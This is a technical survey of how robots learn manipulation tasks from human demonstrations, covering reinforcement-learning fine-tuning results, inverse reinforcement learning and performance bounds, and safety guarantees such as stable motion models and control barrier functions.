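For most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, which gave a reward of 1. Small penalties discouraged slow or jerky movements. The software used these rewards to estimate the *advantage*, *A*, of each action, meaning how much more reward the action led to than the policy usually received in that situation.

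The policy should choose actions with a positive advantage more often, but a large change based on a few lucky attempts could ruin it. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The software maximises the average of

min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*) · *A*)

where clip(*r*) restricts *r* to the range from 1 − *c* to 1 + *c*. If *c* is 0.2 and the policy chose a good action 10% of the time, raising that to 12% improves the result, but going any further in the same update gains nothing. Lei and colleagues apply the formula to every round of the diffusion policy's noise removal. In the second stage, they also reject any update unless a learned model of the task predicts an improvement of at least 5%.

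| Task | After imitation | After batch practice | After final practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a nut | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Putting an orange in a juicer | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Removing the orange | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |
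| Average | 67.8% | 91.8% | 100% |

*Share of successful trials. The first two columns of results come from 50 trials per task; the imitation policy is the better of the two that the researchers tested.*

The final policies succeeded in all 450 trials. A faster version, which produces each action in one step, succeeded in all 550 trials on seven of the tasks. The researchers didn't test the faster version on removing the orange because sudden jumps in the demonstrated movement made it unsafe. The 1,000 successes therefore cover 15 combinations of task and policy, most of them tested 50 times.

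The robot was also faster than the person who had recorded the demonstrations. In the same period, the robot pushed the block into place 20 times, that person 17 times, and a beginner 13 times. Both people were operating the robot remotely, so this doesn't show that it was faster than a person using their own hands.

Success rates fell when the task changed. The pouring policy had practised with nuts and succeeded 90% of the time with water. With a new container, it succeeded only 60% of the time, even after extra training. The folding policy's success rate fell to 80% with a towel of an unfamiliar shape.

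### Learning from good and bad attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied reinforcement learning to one of Physical Intelligence's large vision-language-action models. Each step costs one point, success ends the attempt, and failure brings a large penalty. A second network learns to predict the remaining score. Suppose it expects another 100 steps, and after 50 steps it expects only 30 more. The actions in between have an advantage of

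(−50) + (−30) − (−100) = 20

because they put the robot 20 steps ahead of expectations. The software labels actions "positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the model on both kinds. At run time, the model receives the label "positive" and so produces the sort of action that earned it. Failed attempts remain useful, since they teach the model what belongs under the other label.

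After practising on real robots, the model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and failed about half as often. In a separate test, earlier policies often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97% without new demonstrations or corrections. In box assembly, however, the number of boxes completed per hour fell after one round of practice, then doubled after the next.

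Operators also corrected the robot during some attempts, and the software labelled every correction "positive". Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people always correct well, although they found that even experts could not guarantee consistent quality. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and practice to improve speed and finer details. If the corrections in *Q-OIL* are typical, a fair number of the "positive" labels may be wrong.

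### Whether practice can replace guarantees

Practice after the first demonstrations can make a robot more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee success. In Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, days of practice raised success from 80% to 98% at handing items to people and from 78% to 99% at lifting containers. The company announces a "line of sight" to 99.9%, and it expects further progress because its real robot has so far followed the same learning curve as a simulated one that reached 100%. This is still a forecast, and even the 99% policy fails ten times as often as the target allows.

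Amin and colleagues use a theorem about practice, which shows that a policy restricted in the right way to better-than-usual actions earns at least as much reward as the original policy. The theorem assumes that each action's advantage over the usual is known exactly, but a real system has to estimate it. The theorem also compares the new policy only with the old one, so a dangerous policy could become less dangerous and still be unsafe.

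Practice with a reward provides a measure of success, which demonstrations lack. Researchers can estimate *J* by running the policy and counting successes, but the estimate depends on what counts as a success. In Amin and colleagues' espresso test, spilled coffee counted as a failure, but a reward for a filled cup alone would not penalize spills.

Humanoid ran into a version of this problem. Its policy had to continue smoothly from the movement already under way, but the reward didn't cover that part of its output. Over long training runs, the arm that wasn't needed for the task drifted out of position, and training could eventually break down. The company fixed this by adding a separate term to the loss. It also avoids complicated rewards, because policies often exploit them in unexpected ways.

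A robot's average reward can rise even when the robot has learned nothing useful. In one run at the company Humanoid, it rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But Humanoid had kept running the original policy in a small share of attempts, and that policy's reward had risen just as much because conditions had become easier.

The robot also has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and some of them do damage. Humanoid stops an attempt when the force at the wrist gets too high, then quickly reverses the arm's last movements. The policy learns to trigger this reflex less often, but only by triggering it during training. The reflex would not detect a cup of coffee tipping towards somebody's lap, because that puts very little force on the wrist. In *ALOE* (2026), a person takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone, which protects the phone if she reacts in time.

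During practice, people also judge attempts, put objects back and demonstrate how to recover from failures. Lei and colleagues needed 12.5 hours of demonstrations and nearly 85 hours of practice in total, or about 12 hours of practice per task. They list resetting the scene as a remaining bottleneck. A company can spread this work over shifts, but a resident who wants one robot to put away her mugs would have to do it herself. *HIL-UMI* (2026) notes that the need for physical robots and operators limits how many people can improve a policy in parallel.

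Moving practice away from the real task reduces the danger and some of the work. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the policy practise inside a learned model that predicts what the robot would see next. This avoids broken mugs, but the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The resident could instead let her robot practise with an empty plastic mug, but it would then learn nothing about how hot coffee moves when the arm stops suddenly.

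## Inferring the goal and bounding the loss in performance

A robot trained by reinforcement learning needs someone to define its reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from demonstrations instead. Given a reward, software can calculate a policy's loss, which is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Recorded actions alone aren't enough for this, because they don't show how much worse the demonstrator would have considered the alternatives.

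### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose a resident always carries her mug around a laptop, while the robot has learned to carry it over the laptop. If a longer route costs nothing, all of these rewards make her route optimal:

| Reward | Loss of the robot's policy |
|---|---|
| 1 for putting the mug in the box | 0 |
| The same, minus 0.1 for passing over the laptop | 0.1 |
| The same, minus 50 for passing over the laptop | 50 |
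| 0 for everything | 0 |

The robot's loss could be anything from zero upwards, and more recordings of the same route wouldn't narrow the range. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterized the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy earns the same under it. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the demonstrator's policy as clearly as possible from worse ones, but this rule of thumb gives no evidence that the chosen reward is right.

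Multiplying a reward by 1,000 also leaves the best behaviour unchanged but makes every loss 1,000 times larger. Researchers usually fix the scale, for example by requiring the absolute values of the reward's weights to add up to 1. This still doesn't determine how much the laptop matters compared with the mug.

Some of the ambiguity goes away if we assume that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that, under this kind of model, a constant reward can't explain purposeful behaviour. If the resident has four options at each of 100 steps and the reward is the same everywhere, the model predicts that she chooses at random, so her actual route has a probability of one in 4¹⁰⁰.

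Other ambiguities remain. If the reward also added a point for every centimetre the mug moves towards the box and subtracted one for every centimetre it moves away, every route from the table to the box would gain the same total, ignoring discounting, so her behaviour wouldn't change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reward can be recovered up to a constant if the same person demonstrates in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Even unlimited demonstrations in one kitchen generally aren't enough.

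### Matching the demonstrator's features

It is possible to bound a policy's shortfall without settling on a single reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

*R*(*s*) = *w*₁ · *φ*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₖ · *φ*ₖ(*s*)

Each feature *φ*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and another 1 when it hits something. The weights *w*ᵢ are unknown, but their sizes add up to at most 1. Let *μ*ᵢ(*π*) be the average total of feature *i* over a rollout, with later steps discounted by *γ* as before. A policy's average reward *J* is then the weighted sum of these totals, which gives

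|*J*(*π*_E) − *J*(*π*)| = |Σ *w*ᵢ · (*μ*ᵢ(*π*_E) − *μ*ᵢ(*π*))| ≤ ‖*μ*(*π*_E) − *μ*(*π*)‖

If the distance on the right is at most *ε*, the robot's average reward is within *ε* of the demonstrator's for every permitted set of weights, including the true one.

Suppose a driver averages 6 discounted steps in the middle lane and none in collisions, while the robot averages 5.8 and 0.1. The distance between these two pairs of averages is about 0.22, so the robot's shortfall can't exceed about 0.22, however the driver weighs lanes against collisions. Few people would accept a car that crashed as often as this robot, but the limit is still small because the weights can't add up to more than 1.

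To find a policy that matches, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until the margin is at most *ε*. The final policy is a mixture that picks one of the earlier policies at random before each rollout. The guarantee holds even if the weights the algorithm finds are quite different from the demonstrator's.

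The algorithm compares totals over whole rollouts, so the comparison includes the accumulated effect of copying errors. But the algorithm needs a model or simulator of what each action does.

It also has to estimate the demonstrator's totals from a limited number of recordings. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, this many demonstrations are enough:

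*m* ≥ 2 · ln(2*k* / *δ*) / (*ε*′ · (1 − *γ*))²

where *k* is the number of features and, if there are no other errors, *ε*′ is a third of the permitted shortfall. The number of states does not appear, and extra features add little because only their logarithm counts. Even so, with eight features, *γ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 5%, a permitted shortfall of 1 takes about 10,400 demonstrations. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many.

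Syed and Schapire also point out that a policy that matches the demonstrator performs about as well as she does, so if she performs badly, it does too. Their algorithm can outperform her if the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. It treats learning as a game in which an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the robot perform worst relative to the demonstrator. In a driving task, a policy that collides less often than the demonstrator and keeps to its lane better beats her under any weights the opponent can choose, so the algorithm doesn't have to copy her mistakes.

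Both methods depend on the list of features. If even the best weighting of the features gives a reward that is off by up to *ε*_R in some state, Syed and Schapire's guarantee loosens by 2*ε*_R / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε*_R = 0.1, it loosens by 2 points.

### A network that tells the robot from the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's argument requires someone to write down everything that might matter. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids this by comparing how often the demonstrator and the policy take each action in each state. If these frequencies match exactly, both earn the same average reward under any reward function. However, most combinations of states and actions never occur in a small set of recordings, and a policy that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would have to avoid every missing combination.

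Their algorithm, GAIL, therefore uses a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. For each state and action, it outputs a number *D* between 0 and 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy runs, and the software stores its states and actions.
2. The software adjusts the discriminator to increase the average of log *D* over the policy's actions plus the average of log(1 − *D*) over the demonstrator's. This pushes *D* towards 1 for the policy and towards 0 for the demonstrator.
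3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to reduce log *D*, so that the discriminator mistakes it for the demonstrator more often.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained by reinforcement learning as demonstrators. On a humanoid walking task, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated ant, two feature-matching methods did worse than random actions. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL only on a simple reaching task.

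These results came without a usable bound on performance. The theorem about matching frequencies assumes that the demonstrator's frequencies are known exactly, so it doesn't cover frequencies estimated from a few recordings. It also doesn't show that two networks trained alternately will converge to a good policy.

The discriminator's score can't bound the policy's shortfall in performance either, because a bound needs an upper limit on the difference between the policy and the demonstrator, and the score provides only a lower limit. With the best possible discriminator, the score would measure the true difference. Any other discriminator can only underestimate it, so a low score may mean that the policy is good or that the discriminator is weak.

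GAIL also needed about as much simulated practice as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators with the true reward. A real robot learning to handle mugs would drop many of them during that much practice.

Theorists have since proved bounds for related algorithms. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, list several whose shortfall is at most *ε* after a number of demonstrations and practice runs that each grow in proportion to 1/*ε*². Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many of both. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) improves on these bounds when outcomes vary little from run to run.

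Zhou and colleagues' algorithm needs only twice as much data to halve its error, but this error includes penalties for large rewards and for straying from a reference policy, which help to stabilise training. Under the theorem, the ordinary shortfall can exceed the error by up to the size of these penalties, which collecting more data does not reduce. The bounds also depend on measures of the networks' complexity that would be hard to calculate for a large robot model.

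### A bound from sampled rewards

A bound that protects against every reward that fits the assumptions has to allow for some very unlikely ones. For example, a driver who never crashes might care only about lanes. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) therefore give more weight to rewards that explain the demonstrations well. In their example, a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed could ask for more demonstrations until the bound on its loss fell below an agreed limit.

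The method uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward before anyone has demonstrated anything, and updates it using a model of how the demonstrator chooses her actions:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*c* · *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*c* · *Q*(*s*, *b*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward for taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The number *c* measures how reliable the demonstrator is. If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, she chooses the better one 73% of the time when *c* is 10 and 99.3% of the time when *c* is 50. When *c* is 0, she chooses at random.

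The software then calculates the bound:

1. **Sample rewards.** Starting from one set of weights, it changes them slightly, works out the optimal behaviour under the new weights, and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be. It keeps or rejects the change at random, favouring weights that make the demonstrations more probable. After thousands of repetitions, each reward turns up about as often as its updated probability warrants.
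2. **Calculate the losses.** For each sampled reward, it subtracts the total earned by the robot's policy from the total earned by the best policy for that reward.
3. **Take a high quantile.** It sorts the losses from smallest to largest and returns the one at position

*k* = *N* · *α* + *z* · √(*N* · *α* · (1 − *α*)) − ½, rounded up

Here *N* is the number of samples, *α* is the share of rewards that the bound should cover, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and *α* = 0.95, the calculation is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss. This is 11 places above the obvious estimate, the 950th, to allow for the chance that the sample contains too few bad cases.

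The first 95% figure is the share of plausible rewards under which the policy's loss stays within the bound. The second is the confidence that the software has drawn enough samples to find that level. Running the computation longer can reduce the sampling error, but narrowing the range of plausible rewards requires more information about what the demonstrator wants.

### One demonstration instead of 23,146

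Brown and Niekum generated 200 grids of nine by nine squares with eight kinds of terrain. Each terrain had its own reward, which the software had to infer from optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. A move went sideways 30% of the time. In one comparison, the robot's policy came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm:

| Bound on the policy's loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that held |
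|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled rewards, *α* = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Sampled rewards, *α* = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would require 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method reached with one. Their printed formula gives about 11,800, but either number is far more than someone teaching a robot at home could provide.

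The older bound of 47.53 is uninformative here because it holds for every policy, including the worst possible one. The rewards for any two terrains differ by at most 1, so with *γ* = 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10 points in total. Bringing the bound below 10 would take more than 200 demonstrations.

A second test used a driving simulator with three lanes and open ground on each side. Given one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps, the software had to rank three policies. One avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, another stayed on the road but ignored traffic, and the third tried to hit other cars. For comparison, Brown and Niekum calculated a worst-case bound from feature counts, which puts all the weight on the feature where the policy and the demonstration differ most.

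| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature counts | Bound from sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores traffic | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature counts ranked the safe policy last because the demonstrator had used all three lanes, and a preference for the right lane changed the counts more than dozens of collisions did. The sampled rewards gave the correct order because each of the demonstrator's lane changes made sense if she wanted to avoid cars, which made rewards that penalised collisions more probable. However, Brown and Niekum checked only the ranking. They didn't compare the bounds with the policies' losses under a true reward, so the test can't show whether 0.85 was an upper limit on the safe policy's loss.

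The same calculation can make a policy more cautious. In another small grid, a single demonstration avoided red squares but didn't show how bad they were. Under the most probable reward, red was only slightly worse than white, so the best policy crossed some red squares. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one square at a time, always choosing the change that lowered the 0.99 bound most. The resulting policy took the longer way round. A robot that was unsure about the laptop could do the same.

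### What the 95% depends on

The bound covers rewards drawn from the distribution the software inferred. It applies to the demonstrator's actual reward only if that distribution describes the uncertainty about her reward well. Syed and Schapire's much weaker bound does not need this condition, because it holds for every permitted set of weights and requires no prior or model of human error. Part of the improvement from 23,146 demonstrations to one therefore comes from making stronger assumptions.

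The grid-world tests satisfied most of these assumptions by design. Brown and Niekum drew each true reward from a uniform distribution, and the software used the same distribution as its prior. They also gave the software the relevant features, a model of how moves went astray and, in the main tests, the information that the demonstrations were optimal.

A resident's preferences don't come from a known distribution. Suppose her demonstrations never go near the laptop, so they don't show how much she would mind coffee on it. If the prior gives a 3% chance that she would mind, only about 30 of 1,000 sampled rewards penalise a route over the laptop. Their losses take the last 30 places in the sorted list, so the 961st loss doesn't reflect the risk to the laptop. If the prior gives a 10% chance, the 961st loss does reflect it. In the 3% case, the bound would stay the same even if the 30 losses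 were ten times larger, because it depends on how many losses exceed it, not on their size. Brown and Niekum note that other measures of risk could replace the quantile. One of them, the average of the worst 5% of losses, would reflect those 30.

The list of features matters just as much. If it includes the position of the mug but not the temperature of the coffee, no sampled reward can penalise scalding somebody, so the loss from scalding is zero in every sample, however many samples and demonstrations there are. Even if the list includes temperature, the right weight for it may depend on who is in the room.

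Brown and Niekum tested what happens when the model of human error is wrong. They made the demonstrator choose a random action 20% of the time and calculated the bound with different values of *c*. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that nearly always held and were tighter than the bound from feature counts. With *c* = 50, the bounds were tighter still but often lower than the true loss, because the calculation treated the demonstrator as so reliable that her random actions counted as evidence of what she wanted.

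This is awkward when a novice gives the demonstrations, because someone has to choose *c* before the bound means anything, and the tighter bound will look better. Brown and Niekum left to later research how to choose *c* for a particular person.

A suitable *c* may not exist. The model treats errors as random slips, with worse errors being rarer, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone neglects the laptop on every trip, like the person in Merker and colleagues' example, the software will infer that she doesn't care about it, and further demonstrations will only strengthen that inference.

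Newer methods haven't removed these dependencies. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts with a prior over rewards and a model of how rewards lead to the demonstrator's actions.

### Ranked attempts at Atari games

Brown and Niekum's method solves the whole task again for every candidate reward. This is quick on a grid of 81 squares but slow for a task with camera images. Brown, Coleman and colleagues estimate in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) that drawing a single sample this way for an Atari game would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor. Their method, Bayesian REX, draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

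It is so much faster because it learns from comparisons between demonstrations. If someone says that attempt *j* was better than attempt *i*, the probability of that answer under a reward *R* is

exp(*β* · *R*(*j*)) / (exp(*β* · *R*(*i*)) + exp(*β* · *R*(*j*)))

where *R*(*i*) is the total reward of attempt *i*, and *β* represents how far to trust the comparisons. The software only has to add up rewards over recordings that it already has, without working out the best way to play.

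A neural network first learns to summarise each screen in 64 numbers, partly by predicting the next screen and the player's actions. These numbers are the features, so nobody has to list them by hand. The software adds them up once for each recording, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. To evaluate a policy, the software runs it to find its average features, then multiplies them by each sampled set of weights.

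Learning from rankings could suit people who demonstrate badly, since someone who can't put a mug down neatly may still know which of her attempts was best. In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX always did better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked. The ordinary method did better when there were more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

Brown and colleagues gave the software a ranked set of 12 mediocre attempts at each of five Atari games. Policies trained on the average inferred reward beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the policy averaged 391 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The rankings came from the true scores, however, and people would sometimes rank attempts wrongly.

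They also calculated a lower bound on each policy's reward, by taking the value that 95% of the sampled rewards exceeded:

| Game and policy | Average inferred reward | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
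| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a player who does nothing stays alive until the emulator stops after nearly 100,000 steps. Most of the sampled reward functions give a small reward for each step, so doing nothing earns a high total on average. Its lower bound is low, however, because it scores very badly under some plausible reward functions.

In Breakout, the bound was badly misleading, ranking doing nothing far above the policy that scored 401. The demonstrators had never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the rankings didn't rule out rewards that penalised hitting them. Brown and colleagues then added one attempt by each policy, ranked the good one above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them, and repeated the calculation. The lower bound for the good policy rose to 289.1, and the bound for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

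Adding two more rankings corrected the bound, but someone first had to suspect it was wrong. These bounds are also in units of the inferred reward, which have no fixed relation to points in the game, so a lower bound of 289.1 doesn't guarantee any particular score. The bounds can still help a user choose between policies.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Recent theory has made inference from demonstrations more efficient, mostly under the same kinds of assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one common method's excess error, measured against the best reward in the model, shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no reward in the model describes the demonstrator correctly. But if the model has no feature for the laptop, the method quickly finds the best reward that leaves the laptop out.

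*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with ambiguity by defining one standard reward for each policy and proving how accurately researchers can estimate it from demonstrations. But the standard reward may not be the one the resident has in mind, since other rewards explain her behaviour equally well.

Changing the environment can provide new evidence. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software uses earlier demonstrations to choose the environment for the next ones, and calculates a region in which the true weights should lie. In a kitchen, it might ask the resident to move the laptop into her usual path. If she then takes a detour, the robot learns something it could not have learned from more trips along the old path. The method still assumes that some setting of the weights describes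 her correctly.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting point of each demonstration instead. Their goal is a policy whose loss is at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. They show that some earlier ways of choosing can fail:

- One method asks for a demonstration wherever the quantile bound on the loss is highest. But a high loss from the front door may be due to a bad choice in the kitchen, and a demonstration that started in the kitchen would be more informative.
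- Another asks wherever the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. If several actions are equally good, they remain unpredictable however much the software knows. In a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave, this method kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing.

Bajgar and colleagues' method estimates which demonstration would reveal most about whether the robot's choices are mistakes. It counts a choice as approximately correct if it loses less than *ε* · (1 − *γ*) compared with the best action. If every choice meets this standard, the losses, discounted by *γ* per step, add up to less than *ε*. With *ε* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, each choice must lose less than 0.1.

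They prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach the goal, the first such result for a method that chooses its demonstrations and allows for human error. The probability of 1 − *δ* again refers to the inferred distribution of rewards, so it depends on the prior. The proof requires a finite number of states, complete knowledge of what each action does, and a known value for the demonstrator's reliability. The grid worlds used in the experiments meet all three conditions, but a robot arm working in a kitchen from camera images meets none of them exactly.

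## Safety guarantees for a learned policy

A safety guarantee rules out forbidden states instead of limiting the loss of reward. Control theorists have good methods for proving such a guarantee, but these methods usually require a list of the forbidden states and a model of the dynamics, which predicts how the state changes after each action.

Demonstrations from a non-expert usually don't show what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a resident shows a robot how to carry a mug past her laptop. Her recordings show how the mug moves when handled gently, but not what happens when the gripper bumps into it. Ahmed and colleagues also note that a few noisy demonstrations are a poor basis for a reliable model.

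The mug is also harder to model than the arm. As Kroemer and colleagues explain, a robot may have a motor for every joint, but it can't move the mug until they touch, and the dynamics change abruptly on contact. A slightly different gripper position can determine whether the robot grips the mug or knocks it over. The recordings don't include the forbidden states because the resident avoided them.

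Researchers have tried to guarantee safety by restricting the policy to motions they can analyse, learning a safe set from demonstrations, checking each action before the robot carries it out, and having the robot ask the demonstrator what to do.

### Motions that always reach the target

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, introduced a method called SEDS that learns only motions that are certain to end at the target. It gives the hand a velocity *v* at every position *x* by blending several simple motions:

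*v* = *w*₁(*x*) · *A*₁(*x* − *x*\*) + … + *w*_K(*x*) · *A*_K(*x* − *x*\*)

Here *x*\* is the target, and each matrix *A*ₖ turns the hand's offset from the target into a velocity. The weights *w*ₖ(*x*) are positive, add up to 1 and vary with position, so the hand can follow a curved path. Training fits the weights and matrices to the demonstrations under one condition: for every offset *d* other than zero,

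*d* · *A*ₖ*d* < 0

This means each simple motion always has some component towards the target. The proof measures progress with a Lyapunov function, here half the squared distance to the target. Its rate of change is (*x* − *x*\*) · *v*, which is a weighted sum of negative numbers, so the distance keeps shrinking until the hand arrives, wherever it started.

A blend of simple motions can miss the target even if each motion would reach it on its own. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give an example of two spiralling motions that both reach the target, but from almost every starting point, their blend carries the hand away from it. In another example, three standard methods of fitting a motion to demonstrations all produced regions from which the hand stopped in the wrong place or never arrived.

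The guarantee is useful when someone disturbs the task. A robot arm learned from four demonstrations to put a cup on a saucer, and it adjusted its path when the saucer moved two seconds into the movement. However, the method assumes that a low-level controller can follow the velocities with bounded error (a form of input-to-state stability). It also leaves out grasping, joint limits and obstacles.

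The condition can even force a collision. Suppose the target is on the floor of a box, 10 cm from the nearest wall, and the walls are 20 cm high. The hand starts outside the box, level with the target and 15 cm from it. To clear the rim, the hand would first have to move out to at least 22 cm from the target, but under SEDS that distance can never increase, so every path it can produce from there goes through the wall. The user could avoid this by teaching two movements, one to a point above the box and another down into it.

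The path may also be odd far from the demonstrations. One arm that started to the left of a container went all the way round it and approached from the right. More demonstrations on the left fixed this, but the proof held even before then, because it covers only where the hand ends up. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) likewise points out that SEDS doesn't guarantee convergence to the intended path.

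Newer methods are more flexible. *Cooperative Mobile Manipulation using Learned Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists methods that bend a simple stable motion into a more complicated one and others that apply Lyapunov conditions to flow matching. *Multi-CONDOR* (2026) allows several possible targets, or a whole line of them. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) learns the motion together with proofs that it reaches the target and avoids obstacles, provided the obstacles don't move. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) extends both guarantees to every start and target within a given safe set, whereas earlier methods generally needed a new proof when the target changed. All these proofs concern the robot's motion, so they don't guarantee that it has a firm grip on the cup.

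### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h* gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If a mug has to stay at least 5 cm from a laptop, *h* could be the distance in centimetres minus 5. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the condition that keeps the robot inside. In a common form, the robot must always have an action available for which

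rate of change of *h* ≥ −*c* · *h*

where *c* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside and always chooses such actions therefore never leaves. If noise pushes it slightly outside, *h* is negative, so the condition requires *h* to rise and brings the robot back towards the safe set.

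Distance alone often makes a poor barrier function because a moving arm can't stop instantly. An arm moving at 50 cm/s that can decelerate at 250 cm/s² needs 5 cm to stop. If it is heading toward the edge at that speed and is 3 cm away, it will cross the edge even if it starts braking immediately. A suitable *h* must account for speed, and finding one can be difficult even for specialists.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn *h* from safe demonstrations:

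1. The software draws a small ball around each demonstrated state. Together, the balls form the region that the proof will cover.
2. It samples points from a thin shell around this region and treats them as unsafe, although most may be harmless.
3. It fits a smooth function that is negative on the shell and positive at demonstrated states well inside it. At every demonstrated state, the demonstrator's own action must satisfy the barrier condition with some margin to spare.

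The margins let the proof cover states between the samples. In one test, *h* had to be −0.3 or lower at each sampled point on the shell, and every point on the shell was within 0.033 of a sample. If *h* changes by less than 9 per unit of distance, it can't reach zero between samples. A similar argument covers the barrier condition.

Robey and colleagues' method still requires known dynamics and a specification of which positions are forbidden, and a non-expert rarely has either. The demonstrations help find a region within the permitted positions where the robot can remain, but they don't show that a laptop is fragile.

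The samples also have to be dense. With 20 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional problem needs 400 samples, a six-dimensional one needs 64 million, and an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds needs more than 10¹⁸. Demonstrations reduce the region the samples must cover, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension. Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem only on a two-dimensional problem.

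Another test used two simulated aircraft that had to keep a minimum distance apart. In one version, people provided the demonstrations by steering both aircraft in a browser game. From every starting position tested, the learned barrier function kept the aircraft apart, although they would have collided under their ordinary controller. This is encouraging evidence that people can provide useful data, but it doesn't prove safety for the six-dimensional problem.

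Robey and colleagues advise demonstrators to show how to move away from danger, which careful people rarely do unprompted.

A follow-up, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), allows for errors in the model and sensors, and presents a controller, learned from camera images, for a simulated car. But the proof needs an upper limit on both errors. With a kitchen camera, for example, someone would have to know how far off its estimate of the laptop's position could be in any light.

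### A filter that changes the policy's actions

A barrier function can also protect a policy that somebody has already trained. Before the robot carries out an action, a filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues write this as

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_π‖², subject to: rate of change of *h* ≥ −*c* · *h*

where *u*_π is the policy's proposed action. If that action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

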